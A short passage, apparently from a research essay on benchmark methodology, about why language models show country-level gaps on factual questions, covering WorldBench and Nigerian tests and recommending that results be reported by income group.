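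Factual questions are the least settled case. WorldBench did not compare errors with the amount of text about each country, and the Nigerian tests did not separate the effect of the amount of text from that of how governments publish their statistics. Running the Nigerian questions on countries with similar incomes but different publishing habits would help distinguish between these explanations. Until then, reporting by income group is a sensible default for factual tests, because it takes almost no extra work and has already revealed large gaps.
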